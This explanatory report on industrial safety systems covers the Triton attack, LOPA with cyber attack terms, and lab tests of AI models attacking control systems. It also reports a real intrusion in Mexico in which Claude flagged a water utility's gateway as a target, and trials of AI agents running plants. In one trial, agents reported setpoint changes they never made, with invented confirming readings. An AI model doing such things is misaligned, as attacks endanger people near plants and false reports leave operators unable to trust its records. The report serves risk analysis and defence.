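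The industry was studying this problem well before the attack. Dragos cites a 2011 report from LOGIIC, a joint oil and gas cybersecurity project, that distinguished three ways of connecting an SIS to a control network. Dragos reduces these to two for an attack like Triton. In a tightly coupled design, the safety controllers and their workstation share the control network. This saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their normal screens, but it also lets an intruder on that network attack the SIS directly. In the other design, a firewall that permits only reading separates the safety controllers and their workstation from the control network, so the intruder would also need a flaw in the firewall.

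The drawback of the second design is that engineers must walk to the safety workstation to change anything. Dragos considers this acceptable because safety programs should change much less often than control programs. The FBI goes further and recommends a gateway that physically passes data in only one direction, so that no error in a firewall's settings can open a path back.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells owners to display an alarm whenever the key switch is in "program" and to remove the key and lock it away. Petro Rabigh already had such an alarm. The FBI adds formal procedures for changing the key's position and regular audits of the keys, which would be more likely to catch a key left in "program" when staff clear the alarm every morning. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend backing up the SIS with relief valves and relay-based protection.

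### The security assessment in IEC 61511

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published a year before the attack, already required a security risk assessment covering deliberate attacks as well as human error. The assessment must list the equipment it covers, including devices connected to the SIS, and describe the threats, their possible consequences and the measures against them.

On the gas vessel, the team would start such an assessment by listing everything that can send data to the trip's controller, including the engineering workstation. They would then find out what else the workstation connects to. If it also had a link to the control network, they would have to consider the possibility that someone could use that link to raise the trip setting from 50 to 80 bar. They could remove the link, or keep it and show what would stop the change.

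It is not publicly known whether Petro Rabigh had carried out such an assessment. A good one should have found the network path and the workstation's exposure. It might not have changed how people handled the keys, because the plant already had a physical barrier and an alarm that showed when it was open, and people had grown used to ignoring both. Even if an assessment requires a key to be in "run", only regular checks can confirm that it is. LOPA's requirement that a layer be auditable should therefore extend to security. For the vessel, staff would check the key, the running program and the network connections as routinely as they test the shutdown valve.

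### Further attacks

By late December 2017, some of the malware's files were freely available online, according to Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* (2018). CISA warned that other groups could use them as a starting point. Adapting them would take a lot of work, because each SIS protects a different process and the original malware was specific to one version of one controller. In CISA's tests, the sample did not work on earlier or later versions, but CISA could not rule out that a modified copy, or an attack using a different flaw, would. The FBI advises owners of other brands of controller to take the same precautions.

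In April 2019, FireEye reported finding the group, with new tools, at a second critical infrastructure site, but did not report a second attack on safety controllers. Three years later, the FBI said the institute was still targeting energy companies.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, still listed only the 2017 campaign as of its last update in April 2026. The entry covers only this malware, so it would not include an attack on an SIS that used different tools, or one that the owner had mistaken for a mechanical fault.

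## What a deliberate attacker does to the risk calculation

An attacker invalidates the assumption in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) that protection layers fail independently. Someone who opens the gas vessel's feed valve will also try to silence the alarm and disable the trip, because otherwise the attack will probably fail. If the attacker has access like the Triton intruders had, multiplying random failure rates can understate the risk more than a thousandfold.

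### The gas vessel under attack

Suppose that once in a thousand years an attacker takes over the vessel's pressure loop, alarm and safety instrumented system (SIS) together. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. A team that entered the attack in its LOPA as an ordinary initiating event would credit the operator, the trip and the relief valve as usual:

$$0.001 \times 0.1 \times 0.00876 \times 0.01 \approx 8.8 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per year}.$$

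But the attack has already defeated the alarm and the trip, so each of them fails with a probability of 1. Only the relief valve is left:

$$0.001 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}\ \text{per year}.$$

The second result is ten times the company's target and more than 1,100 times the first. It doesn't depend on how reliable the trip is, so a better transmitter or more frequent proof tests would not improve it.

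A hardwired trip would help, because the attacker cannot reprogram it. If its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01, ruptures from the attack fall to $10^{-7}$ a year. Adding the $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ from accidental failures gives a total just under the target of $10^{-6}$.

| Attack defeats control, alarm and SIS | Ruptures per year, relief valve only | Ruptures per year, relief valve and hardwired trip |
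|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Once in 1,000 years | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Once in 10,000 years | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ |

Both columns assume that the relief valve can vent the gas even if the attacker has shut the outlet. The last column also assumes that the two devices fail independently. If deposits block both on one demand in a thousand, an attack that occurs once in a thousand years causes $10^{-6}$ ruptures a year by this route alone, which already equals the target.

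### Cyber LOPA

The vessel example treats the attack as a complete success. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, give each step a probability instead and work out how reliable the safety instrumented function (SIF) then has to be. Their method has four attack terms:

- $a_B$ is the probability that an attacker takes over the basic process control system (BPCS) directly.
- $a_S$ is the probability that an attacker takes over the SIS directly.
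- $a_{BS}$ is the probability that an attacker who controls the BPCS can use its data link to take over the SIS.
- $a_{SB}$ is the probability of the same step in the other direction.

The probability that the attacker ends up with both systems is

$$P_{\text{both}} = a_B(a_S + a_{BS}) + a_S a_{SB} - a_B a_S (a_{BS}+a_{SB}).$$

Without a link between the systems, the last two terms are zero and the formula reduces to $a_B a_S$, the ordinary LOPA product. Even this may underestimate the risk, because one engineer's stolen password may open both systems.

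Tantawy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor that could overflow, controlled by a real industrial control system at Qatar University. They estimated $a_B$ at 0.033 and $a_{SB}$ at 0.28 from their own break-in attempts and a public vulnerability database. For the SIS, which they had not yet designed, they chose 0.003 for $a_S$ and 0.0426 for $a_{BS}$ as reasonable targets. With these values, the probability that an attacker compromises both systems is 0.0023. Multiplying the separate probabilities of losing each system would give 0.00015, about 16 times too low.

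The required reliability of the SIF follows from

$$\text{PFD} \le \frac{\beta - \gamma_1 a_S - \gamma_2 a_{BS}(1-a_S)}{(\gamma_3 - \gamma_2 a_{BS})(1-a_S)} .$$

Here $\beta$ is the tolerable accident frequency. $\gamma_1$ is the accident frequency if direct attacks on the SIS always succeeded, $\gamma_2$ is the frequency if an attacker who had taken over the BPCS always got from there to the SIS, and $\gamma_3$ is the frequency if hardware faults always stopped the SIF from working. The numerator is therefore the part of $\beta$ left for hardware faults after subtracting the share due to attacks.

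For the reactor, $\beta$ is $10^{-6}$ a year. The table gives the case study's results, plus a last row that applies the same formula to a larger $a_S$.

| Assumption about attacks | Highest acceptable PFD | Required risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional LOPA, no successful attacks | 0.0088 | 113 times |
| BPCS open to attack, SIS perfectly secure | 0.0085 | 117 times |
| $a_S$ = 0.003, $a_{BS}$ = 0.0426 | 0.0020 | 500 times |
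| $a_S$ = 0.004, $a_{BS}$ = 0.03 | 0.0015 | 650 times |
| $a_S$ = 0.006, $a_{BS}$ = 0.0426 | None | Impossible |

The first four rows all fall within SIL 2, so a company that looked only at the SIL band would not see the difference between them. A SIF as reliable as the gas vessel's trip, with a PFD of 0.00876, would just satisfy conventional LOPA but miss the third row's requirement by a factor of more than four. In the last row, attacks alone exceed the target, so no SIF is reliable enough. The owner would have to make the SIS harder to attack or add protection outside it.

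The required risk reduction of 500 is much less certain than the method used to calculate it. The calculation assumes that an operator stops nine overflows in ten, even during an attack. But an attacker who controls the BPCS may be able to falsify the operator's screen. If we assume that the operator stops none of the overflows started by an attack, the required risk reduction rises to about 30,000, which is SIL 4.

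The formula also raises the figure by using the same attack probabilities when an ordinary fault starts the overflow, which gives the SIS a 0.44 per cent chance of already being under an attacker's control. Because the case study assumes that attackers reach the control network once in a hundred years, each successful intruder would have to stay in the SIS for about a century to keep it compromised 0.44 per cent of the time. Overflows that start with an ordinary fault while the SIS is compromised account for roughly three quarters of the accident frequency in the third row, while overflows that an attacker starts account for only about 3 per cent. Tantawy and colleagues present the case study as an illustration, and it is more useful for comparing designs than for choosing a SIL.

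### The dispute over attack frequency

Tantawy and colleagues divide the rate at which attackers reach the control network into four parts, one for outsiders on the internet and three for insiders on the corporate network, in the buffer zone between networks, and on the control network itself. A company could estimate the insider rates from how many employees have access and how long they work, although this doesn't show how many would misuse that access. Tantawy and colleagues accept that nobody can accurately estimate the outsider rate, which depends on the company's public profile and on political events, and changes over time.

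Past attacks are a poor guide too. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The vessel calculation depends on the frequency of a much rarer event, an attack that also defeats the SIS. If Triton is the only one so far, the 95 per cent confidence range for the expected number of such attacks runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the upper limit is roughly 220 times the lower. Undetected attacks would add to the uncertainty.

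Attackers also respond to defences by looking for another route when one is closed, whereas improving a valve does not make a transmitter more likely to fail. A single flaw in a widely used controller can expose many plants at once, so even if the average rate of attacks is low, many plants could be attacked in the same week.

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) and the security review of a hazard study avoid the problem by leaving likelihood out. But the gas vessel then passes the security review with its relief valve alone, which is not enough if an attack succeeds once in a thousand years. Entering the attack in LOPA as a yearly event would be too strict, because even with the hardwired trip, the calculated frequency would be one rupture in 10,000 years, a hundred times the target.

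Tantawy and colleagues show that leaving attacks out of a layer of protection analysis has the same effect as setting their probability to zero, which is probably the worst estimate available. They suggest that engineers who do not want to choose an attack frequency test how much the result depends on it.

For the vessel, such a test settles the decision. After accidental failures are counted, the target allows about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ ruptures a year from attacks. With only the relief valve, successful attacks would have to be rarer than once in 80,000 years to meet it, and no owner could defend that claim. Adding the hardwired trip relaxes the limit to once in 800 years. The owner can't prove that either, but can see that the trip is worth fitting without agreeing on how often attacks will succeed.

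### Laboratory tests of AI attackers

AI could make attacks more frequent by speeding up skilled attackers or by letting less skilled people attempt them. An early sign came in summer 2025 from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, which had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had given Claude ready-made tools, but Anthropic has since released more capable models.

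Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy and defence contractor, reported a larger test on 6 October 2026. It built a small imitation factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, operator screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It gave frontier AI models eight attack objectives, and they achieved all eight, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). One model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Another found the robotic arm and moved it.

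In one test, a model took over the control-room display that operators use to watch and command the plant. It found that one gateway had working connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. From there it could have commanded the controllers and falsified the screens at the same time. This result matters most for LOPA because a study might list a control failure and an operator's response to the alarm as separate steps, when both would depend on this gateway. In a different test, a model identified a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out a route that might have given it control under the right conditions.

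In the test, people told the models which parts of the network to work on but gave them no engineering documents. The models had to wait for human approval before every exploit and every action with a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The test therefore shows that the models could find and carry out the steps, but not how they would have behaved without these approvals, which a real attacker could drop.

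Firewalls and network separation slowed the models and blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models often found another way. But a setting that someone has to change at the machine, like the key switch on a Triconex safety controller, is a stronger barrier to a 16-minute attack than to an intruder who can wait for months. A fast attack also gives staff much less time to notice the intruder.

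Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the test's objectives and environment and did not name the models, and that the results need independent replication. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, as it sells a product, described in ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*, for diverting AI attackers away from important systems. Neither Help Net Security nor InfoCom lists an SIS among the equipment, so the test reveals little about the step Triton attempted.

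Frenos, a security company, tested planning rather than action. It gave ten models a description of a simulated water or power system, the access an attacker already had, the possible actions and a goal, and then checked whether each plan would have reached the goal in the simulation. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives these success rates:

| Models | Plans that reached the goal |
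|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Most of the 16,980 tests did not cover complete attacks. They consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 full plans and 576 runs in a simulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos says the research does not show that a model can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. Like Booz Allen, Frenos sells a related service, simulated attacks on industrial systems, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*.

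Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no such product to sell. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one of which requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during an attempt improved its performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget could therefore get further with the same model.

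AI companies can watch for misuse of the models they host but can't monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks in general. Frenos found a much wider gap in industrial planning, so open-weight models may lag by more months there, though neither result measures that lag directly.

### The water utility in Monterrey

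Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into government organisations in Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says that the security firm Gambit recovered the attacker's materials and that Dragos examined one victim, a municipal water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos counts 11 government bodies, while Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* gives nine.

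The attacker had been looking for data to steal. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Claude, the AI the attacker was using, identified the neighbouring control environment without being prompted about industrial systems. It marked the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target, and the attacker told it to attack. The login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

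A person chose the victims and gave the instructions, so the attack was not autonomous. The AI created no new kind of exploit. Its main contributions were noticing a route towards the plant that the attacker had not been looking for and doing much of the technical work quickly. Ordinary password security stopped this attacker, but in LOPA terms, the AI may have increased the number of attackers who reach the edge of a control network.

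### Knowledge of the plant

An attacker who gets into a control system does not necessarily know how to wreck the equipment. Kaspersky's industrial security team reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and called many attempts to interfere with automation "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Most of the attacks used familiar methods such as phishing and ransomware, and only a few reached machinery.

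Help Net Security contrasts two of those cases. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other case, someone wrote malware to sabotage Israeli water plants but never finished the part that would have done the damage, and a coding error made the program delete itself. The article argues that attackers need to understand the equipment to cause serious damage rather than a nuisance, and that few attackers yet do.

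An attacker targeting the gas vessel would need to know that shutting the outlet doubles the rise in pressure, and whether the relief valve could handle it. A HAZOP worksheet lists much of this, so a company should protect its hazard studies as carefully as its passwords. Language models might also supply some of it. The models that Lee, Park and colleagues tested got most of their HAZOP scenarios wrong, but an attacker with time to check them needs only one that works. In Monterrey, the AI recognised an industrial gateway, which takes far less knowledge than choosing the valve movements that would cause an accident.

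Motive also limits how often attacks happen. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organised criminals usually want money and have little interest in hurting people. Katell Thielemann of Gartner worries instead about activists and others with personal or political motives, who could use AI to study public drawings and manuals. Dragos has found several groups already mapping control loops and learning how to disrupt processes.

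In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, Help Net Security reports. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. They can't be used to measure how much AI has changed the rate of attacks, because we don't know how many would have happened without it.

In laboratory tests, AI has shortened the part of an attack that gets from the outer network to the control screens. There is much less evidence about the steps that would burst the vessel, which are disabling the SIS and moving the valves in a way that the relief valve cannot handle. If AI made complete attacks ten times as frequent, the vessel would face one every hundred years instead of one every thousand. With both the relief valve and the hardwired trip in place, attacks would then cause $10^{-6}$ ruptures a year,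 leaving none of the target for accidental ruptures.

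## Whether AI control raises or lowers the demand on safety systems

Attacks on safety systems are rare, but pumps fail and valves stick in every plant. Whether such a fault ends in a trip depends on how well the control system and the operators respond. A learned controller could lower the demand rate by handling faults that would otherwise have caused a trip. It could also raise the rate by mishandling disturbances that ordinary control would have absorbed, or by running the plant closer to its limits.

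A short formula compares the trips an AI prevents with the ones it causes. Suppose that each year a plant has $S$ serious faults, which would trip it under ordinary control, and $H$ harmless disturbances, which would not. If the AI fails to prevent a trip in a share $p$ of the serious faults, and turns a share $w$ of the harmless disturbances into trips, the plant trips

$$D = pS + wH$$

times a year, compared with $S$ times without the AI. The AI therefore reduces demands only if $wH$ is smaller than $(1-p)S$. Simulations give a rough idea of $p$ and a much poorer one of $w$. Companies that run learned controllers in real plants have published little about either.

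### Language-model agents on a simulated acetone plant

The tutorial by Vyas, Gill and colleagues explained how to build a language-model agent that responds to faults, but it gave no results. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports results for such an agent in a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standby spares, and 11 safety instrumented functions (SIFs). After monitoring software detects a fault, the agent can change a setpoint, cut production, start a spare pump or request emergency cooling. It cannot alter or bypass the SIFs, which read the true state of the plant even when a control sensor is wrong.

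Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling water. Where the faults would trip the plant, they last at least ten minutes beyond when the trip would have happened, so an agent cannot succeed just by waiting. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with an agent, for four language models and five ways of checking an action before it takes effect.

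| Check on the agent's action | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond being a valid command | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Same language model acts as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation on a copy of the plant | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The three larger models reduced the stops to between 5 and 8, but they did about as well without a check. Nearly all of their benefit came from having an agent that could start a spare pump or cut production in time.

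The checks made much more difference to Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Without them, it did nothing in four scenarios where a single pump had failed and a spare was ready. With the fixed rules, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. The rules require an agent to fill in a structured record of its evidence and the procedure it is following, and Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that this may have guided the model to a usable command. The improvement may therefore not have come from blocking dangerous actions. Using Llama to judge its own proposals made the results worse.

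Some checks also seemed to help when an agent could act more often. In a separate series, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. It had 9 stops with no check, 11 with a judge, and 5 with either fixed rules or simulation.

Some of the agent's actions made a fault worse. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the target level for the drum, which drew out more liquid, and the plant tripped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. Either outcome counts as one trip, but the earlier trip would have left an operator about a third of the time to intervene.

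Other trips were the right outcome. In four scenarios the column lost most of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. An agent that kept trying to avoid a trip in such a case could hold the plant close to a limit for longer than necessary, so fewer trips do not necessarily mean less danger.

The benchmark has several limits that affect how far its results apply to real safety systems:

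- Vyas and Mercangöz chose the trip settings for the simulation without a hazard study. Tighter settings would leave an agent less time to respond.
- The simulation that checks actions is an exact copy of the plant, including its current state. A real plant's digital twin, a running simulation that engineers match to the equipment, would contain errors.
- The simulated clock stopped while the agent was choosing an action. In the slowest combination, a decision took almost seven minutes on average.
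- Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

The results also count plant stops rather than demands on the safety system. Five of the 11 SIFs can act without stopping the plant. One of these cuts the heating and opens the vents when the reactor reaches 4 bar, while a separate SIF stops the plant at 4.35 bar. An agent that held the pressure between these values would count as having avoided a stop, even though a SIF had acted.

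### Trips that an agent causes

OperAItor's results would put $p$ at about 0.39, or seven stops out of the original 18. But only two of its scenarios would have ended without a stop under ordinary control, which is too few to estimate $w$.

A study from the Saudi chemical company SABIC, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), tested AI agents on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant. Each agent faced 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise, in runs of up to 48 hours. The plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs under basic control. It never tripped under Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it tripped once under Sonnet at low effort and twice under GLM-5.2.

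Each of the four agent configurations had 15 runs in which the disturbance was harmless and the right response was to do nothing. The agents acted anyway in 42 of these 60 runs, with no serious effect in 41. In the remaining run, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a random change in the feed as several simultaneous faults, and its corrections drained a vessel until a low-level interlock tripped the plant. Each correction had passed the checks, which tested actions one at a time and so missed their combined effect.

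One trip in 60 harmless disturbances gives a $w$ of about 0.017, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 0.0004 to 0.09. The table applies this estimate and OperAItor's 0.39 to a plant that has one serious fault a year and so would trip once a year without AI.

| Harmless disturbances | Trips a year with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Once a week | 1.3 | 0.4 to 5 |
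| Once a day | 6.5 | 0.5 to 33 |

The rows differ only in the number of harmless disturbances, yet the agent goes from preventing almost half the trips to causing most of them. The figures come from two different simulated plants, and the 60 runs used only five kinds of disturbance, so the true uncertainty is larger than the range shown. Choosing the best model would probably help, but Sonnet's clean record at high effort covers only 15 harmless cases and is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 18 per cent.

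Well-designed conventional control did as well as the best agents. Alhazmi also ran the plant with automatic loops that adjust the feed composition and cut production as a limit approaches, and the plant never tripped. The basic controller had failed because these loops were off, and a simple table of rules also prevented the 15 trips when it could switch them on. Sonnet identified the cause of all 15 dangerous disturbances, while the rule table identified two. This ability could matter for faults that no rule covers, but the benchmark contains none.

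### The margin that agents keep

Alhazmi's results also bear on the argument that optimisation uses up operating margin. The reactor trips at 3,000 kilopascals. In the dangerous disturbances, pressure peaked at an average of 2,774 with Sonnet and 2,797 with the conventional loops, so Sonnet kept about 11 per cent more distance from the trip. It did this by feeding about 19 per cent less of one reactant. Alhazmi suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe. A plant owner would want this too, but restoring production might use up the extra margin. The experiment shows that an agent can be cautious when its instructions put safety before production, but it did not test what happens when they give production more weight.

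*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) provides some evidence of how often a safety system intervenes when a plant operates at a limit. Every five minutes, an agent chose purity targets for a simulated distillation column, and a model predictive controller carried them out. A separate program, the gate, simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and blocked it if the column would cross any of nine limits. The gate intervened 590 times in 250 runs, and 534 of those interventions came where the operating target lay exactly on a limit. Even tiny rounding errors had counted as violations there until Rosenthal added a tolerance.

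Those limits cover product purity as well as physical hazards, so a blocked proposal is not the same as a safety system trip. The pattern still supports the margin argument, because most interventions occurred where there was no margin. It also suggests that keeping targets slightly inside the limit would be an easy way to reduce interventions.

The agent's performance also depended on the task. When the column had to move to a new target away from its usual conditions, the agent could reduce the accumulated error to about a third of what the model predictive controller achieved by itself. When the column had to recover from a disturbance, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's. Rosenthal recommends leaving routine regulation to the conventional controller. In most continuous plants, ordinary disturbances are far more common than changes of target, so the agent's larger error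 after disturbances probably affects the demand rate more than its smaller error during target changes.

Small changes to an agent can also change these results. The agent abandoned its purity specification in 6 of 10 runs, but after Rosenthal added one line to its instructions, the number fell to zero. This fix is encouraging, though a later edit could just as easily reintroduce the problem.

### Agents on a working plant

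In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on real equipment. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, like the systems that serve industrial dry rooms. The agents had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it, and reached the target in 12 of 14 runs.

Every command had to pass through a software limit, which checked that the agent was allowed to change the setpoint, that the new value was in range, that no person had recently made a change, and that the agent was not moving the setpoint too far or too fast. The limit refused 25 of 61 commands, 15 because the agent had chosen a setpoint it was not allowed to change, nine because it had reached the limit on total change, and one because the step was too large.

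The refusal rate of 41 per cent would probably have been far lower if the agents had known which setpoint they could use. Joo and Kim deliberately did not tell them, so they had to learn it from the refusals. Eleven of the 15 forbidden commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documents recommend adjusting together with the air temperature.

The software limit is not a safety instrumented system (SIS), because it checks commands rather than the state of the plant. On the gas vessel, a similar limit would refuse a command to raise the setpoint to 55 bar. If the feed valve jammed open, the limit would have no command to refuse and would do nothing as the pressure rose. It also has no valve of its own to stop the feed. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), it would count as part of the basic process control system (BPCS) and receive only limited credit. Because the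 limit checks commands, its refusals are not demands on a safety system, and their number need not match how often the plant trips or comes close to tripping.

The study also gives a reason not to use the agent's own reports when counting demands on safety systems. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it issued no commands, and for four of them it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. Joo and Kim recommend treating the software limit's log as the record of what happened.

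### Learned controllers in production

Reinforcement-learning controllers have run for longer on real plants than language-model agents, but most of the published results concern energy and product quality. ENEOS Materials has used one on a butadiene column since 2022. Its staff told Yokogawa that the controller keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of the target and that they would like to reach 2 per cent. These figures don't show how far the target is from the level at which the column would flood or a SIF would act.

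The column kept its conventional protection. According to Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said the controller had run without model-related problems through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. Neither company's account gives the number of trips or alarms. Sakura's statement cannot replace those numbers, because a company might not count a trip that began with a steam failure as model-related, even if an operator would have handled the failure better.

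The column is probably steadier now that the controller adjusts it continuously, where operators used to adjust it periodically by hand. If the target level stayed the same, a steadier column should trigger its alarms less often. This is a reasonable inference from the companies' claims, but only the alarm log could confirm it.

Yokogawa has since installed several cooperating AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, by washing the natural gas with an amine solution. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* says that engineers trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Cook's (2025) *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas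 Plant* reports reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and about 5 per cent in electricity use, though these are again the companies' own figures.

The amine saving's effect on margin depends on how the AI achieved it. Operators often circulate more amine than they need so that the unit can absorb a sudden increase in acid gas. If the AI saves amine by reacting faster to changes in the gas, the unit may be as well protected as before. But if it just circulates less, a surge would be more likely to reach the treated gas. The companies were still carrying out a detailed evaluation at the time of the announcement. To show which explanation is right, that evaluation would need to report how the unit responded to surges as well as how much amine it used.

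Refineries are a more direct test of the margin argument. Imubit, a company in Houston, sells neural-network optimisers that write setpoints to a refinery's control system in closed loop. Refineries usually use such an optimiser to produce more of the valuable products from the same equipment, which often means operating closer to a constraint. A conventional controller and the SIS normally stay in place underneath. There appears to be no public count of refinery trips before and after these systems were installed, and their financial benefit does not show whether trips became more frequent.

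### The record of conventional advanced control

Refineries have used model predictive control since the 1970s, often to run closer to their limits, and this history is the nearest available guide to what learned optimisers will do over decades. The technology spread, which suggests that running closer to limits does not usually cause frequent trips. If it did, owners would have noticed the lost production and many would have switched the controllers off.

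This is good evidence against a large increase in trips but weaker evidence against a small one. OperAItor gives $20,000 as an illustrative cost for a stop. At that price, an optimiser that earned $200,000 a year could cause nine extra stops a year and still make a profit. A large refinery unit would lose far more from each stop, so its owner would tolerate fewer. But if demands on the gas vessel's trip rose only from one in ten years to one a year, the pressure would still get past the trip about seven times as often, and the owner might not see one shutdown a year as a reason to change anything.

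The comparison also has limits. A conventional predictive controller chooses each move by solving the same stated problem, using a model and constraints that engineers can read, whereas they cannot check a neural network in this way. The record of conventional control is therefore better evidence of the effect of moving setpoints than of the effect of a controller's mistakes.

A plant can lose safety margin without recording more trips, because an operator may step in just before a trip or a manager may raise the trip setting. Studies of advanced control usually report throughput, energy use and product quality, which are the reasons for buying it, and seldom report how long operators have to respond after an alarm.

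### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which involved no learned controller or optimiser, shows that a plant can lose its safety margin without a record of trips to reveal it. Operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance and filled it far above its normal level. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that the start-up procedure called for a low liquid level, but operators commonly ran the level higher because losing it could damage the furnace and delay production. In most start-ups over the previous five years, the level had gone above the range of the transmitter, which could measure only about the bottom nine feet of a tower some 170 feet tall. On the day of the accident, one high-level alarm sounded, a second failed, and the tower had no automatic trip on high level. Liquid eventually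 reached the top. The relief valves opened and kept the tower from bursting, but they discharged into a drum that vented to the open air. The drum overflowed, and the vapour ignited.

Each earlier start-up with a high level was a warning, but a count of trips would have included none of them. A company that had used the plant's records to track the hours above the normal level would have seen that people no longer kept to the written limit.

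Those records would also have been poor training data for an AI. In many of the recorded start-ups, the level went out of range without harming the tower, so a program trained to imitate the operators would have learned to overfill it. A program trained on a simulator could have learned to do the same if engineers had fitted the simulator to those readings. During the accident, an AI would have received the same false reading as the operators, since the transmitter showed the level falling while it was rising. An automatic high-level trip with its own sensor would have protected the tower whether an operator or an AI was running it.

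### Measurements that would settle the question

A useful study would compare trips, alarms and time near limits before and after the introduction of AI, both on the units that get it and on units that do the same job without it. Looking only at the units with AI can mislead, because other changes at the site may affect the results. Suppose a unit's trips fall from four a year to three after it gets a learned controller, while trips on an identical unit without one fall from four to two because the site has replaced some old transmitters. The first unit's record alone would suggest that the controller helped, even though trips fell further on the unit without it.

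Counting trips alone would be a slow way to find out whether AI control changes the demand on safety systems. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the trip rate, researchers would need about 68 trips in total. If each unit normally trips once a year, that means about 23 years of operation with AI and 23 without, which twelve units in each group could complete in two years. If the normal rate is once in ten years, a two-year study would need 120 units in each group.

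Data on alarms and pressures give results much sooner because they accumulate every day. The records that would show drift on the gas vessel, such as the time between alarm and trip, would also be useful here. Analysts should count alarms at the old alarm setting throughout, because raising that setting along with the setpoint could hide a loss of margin.

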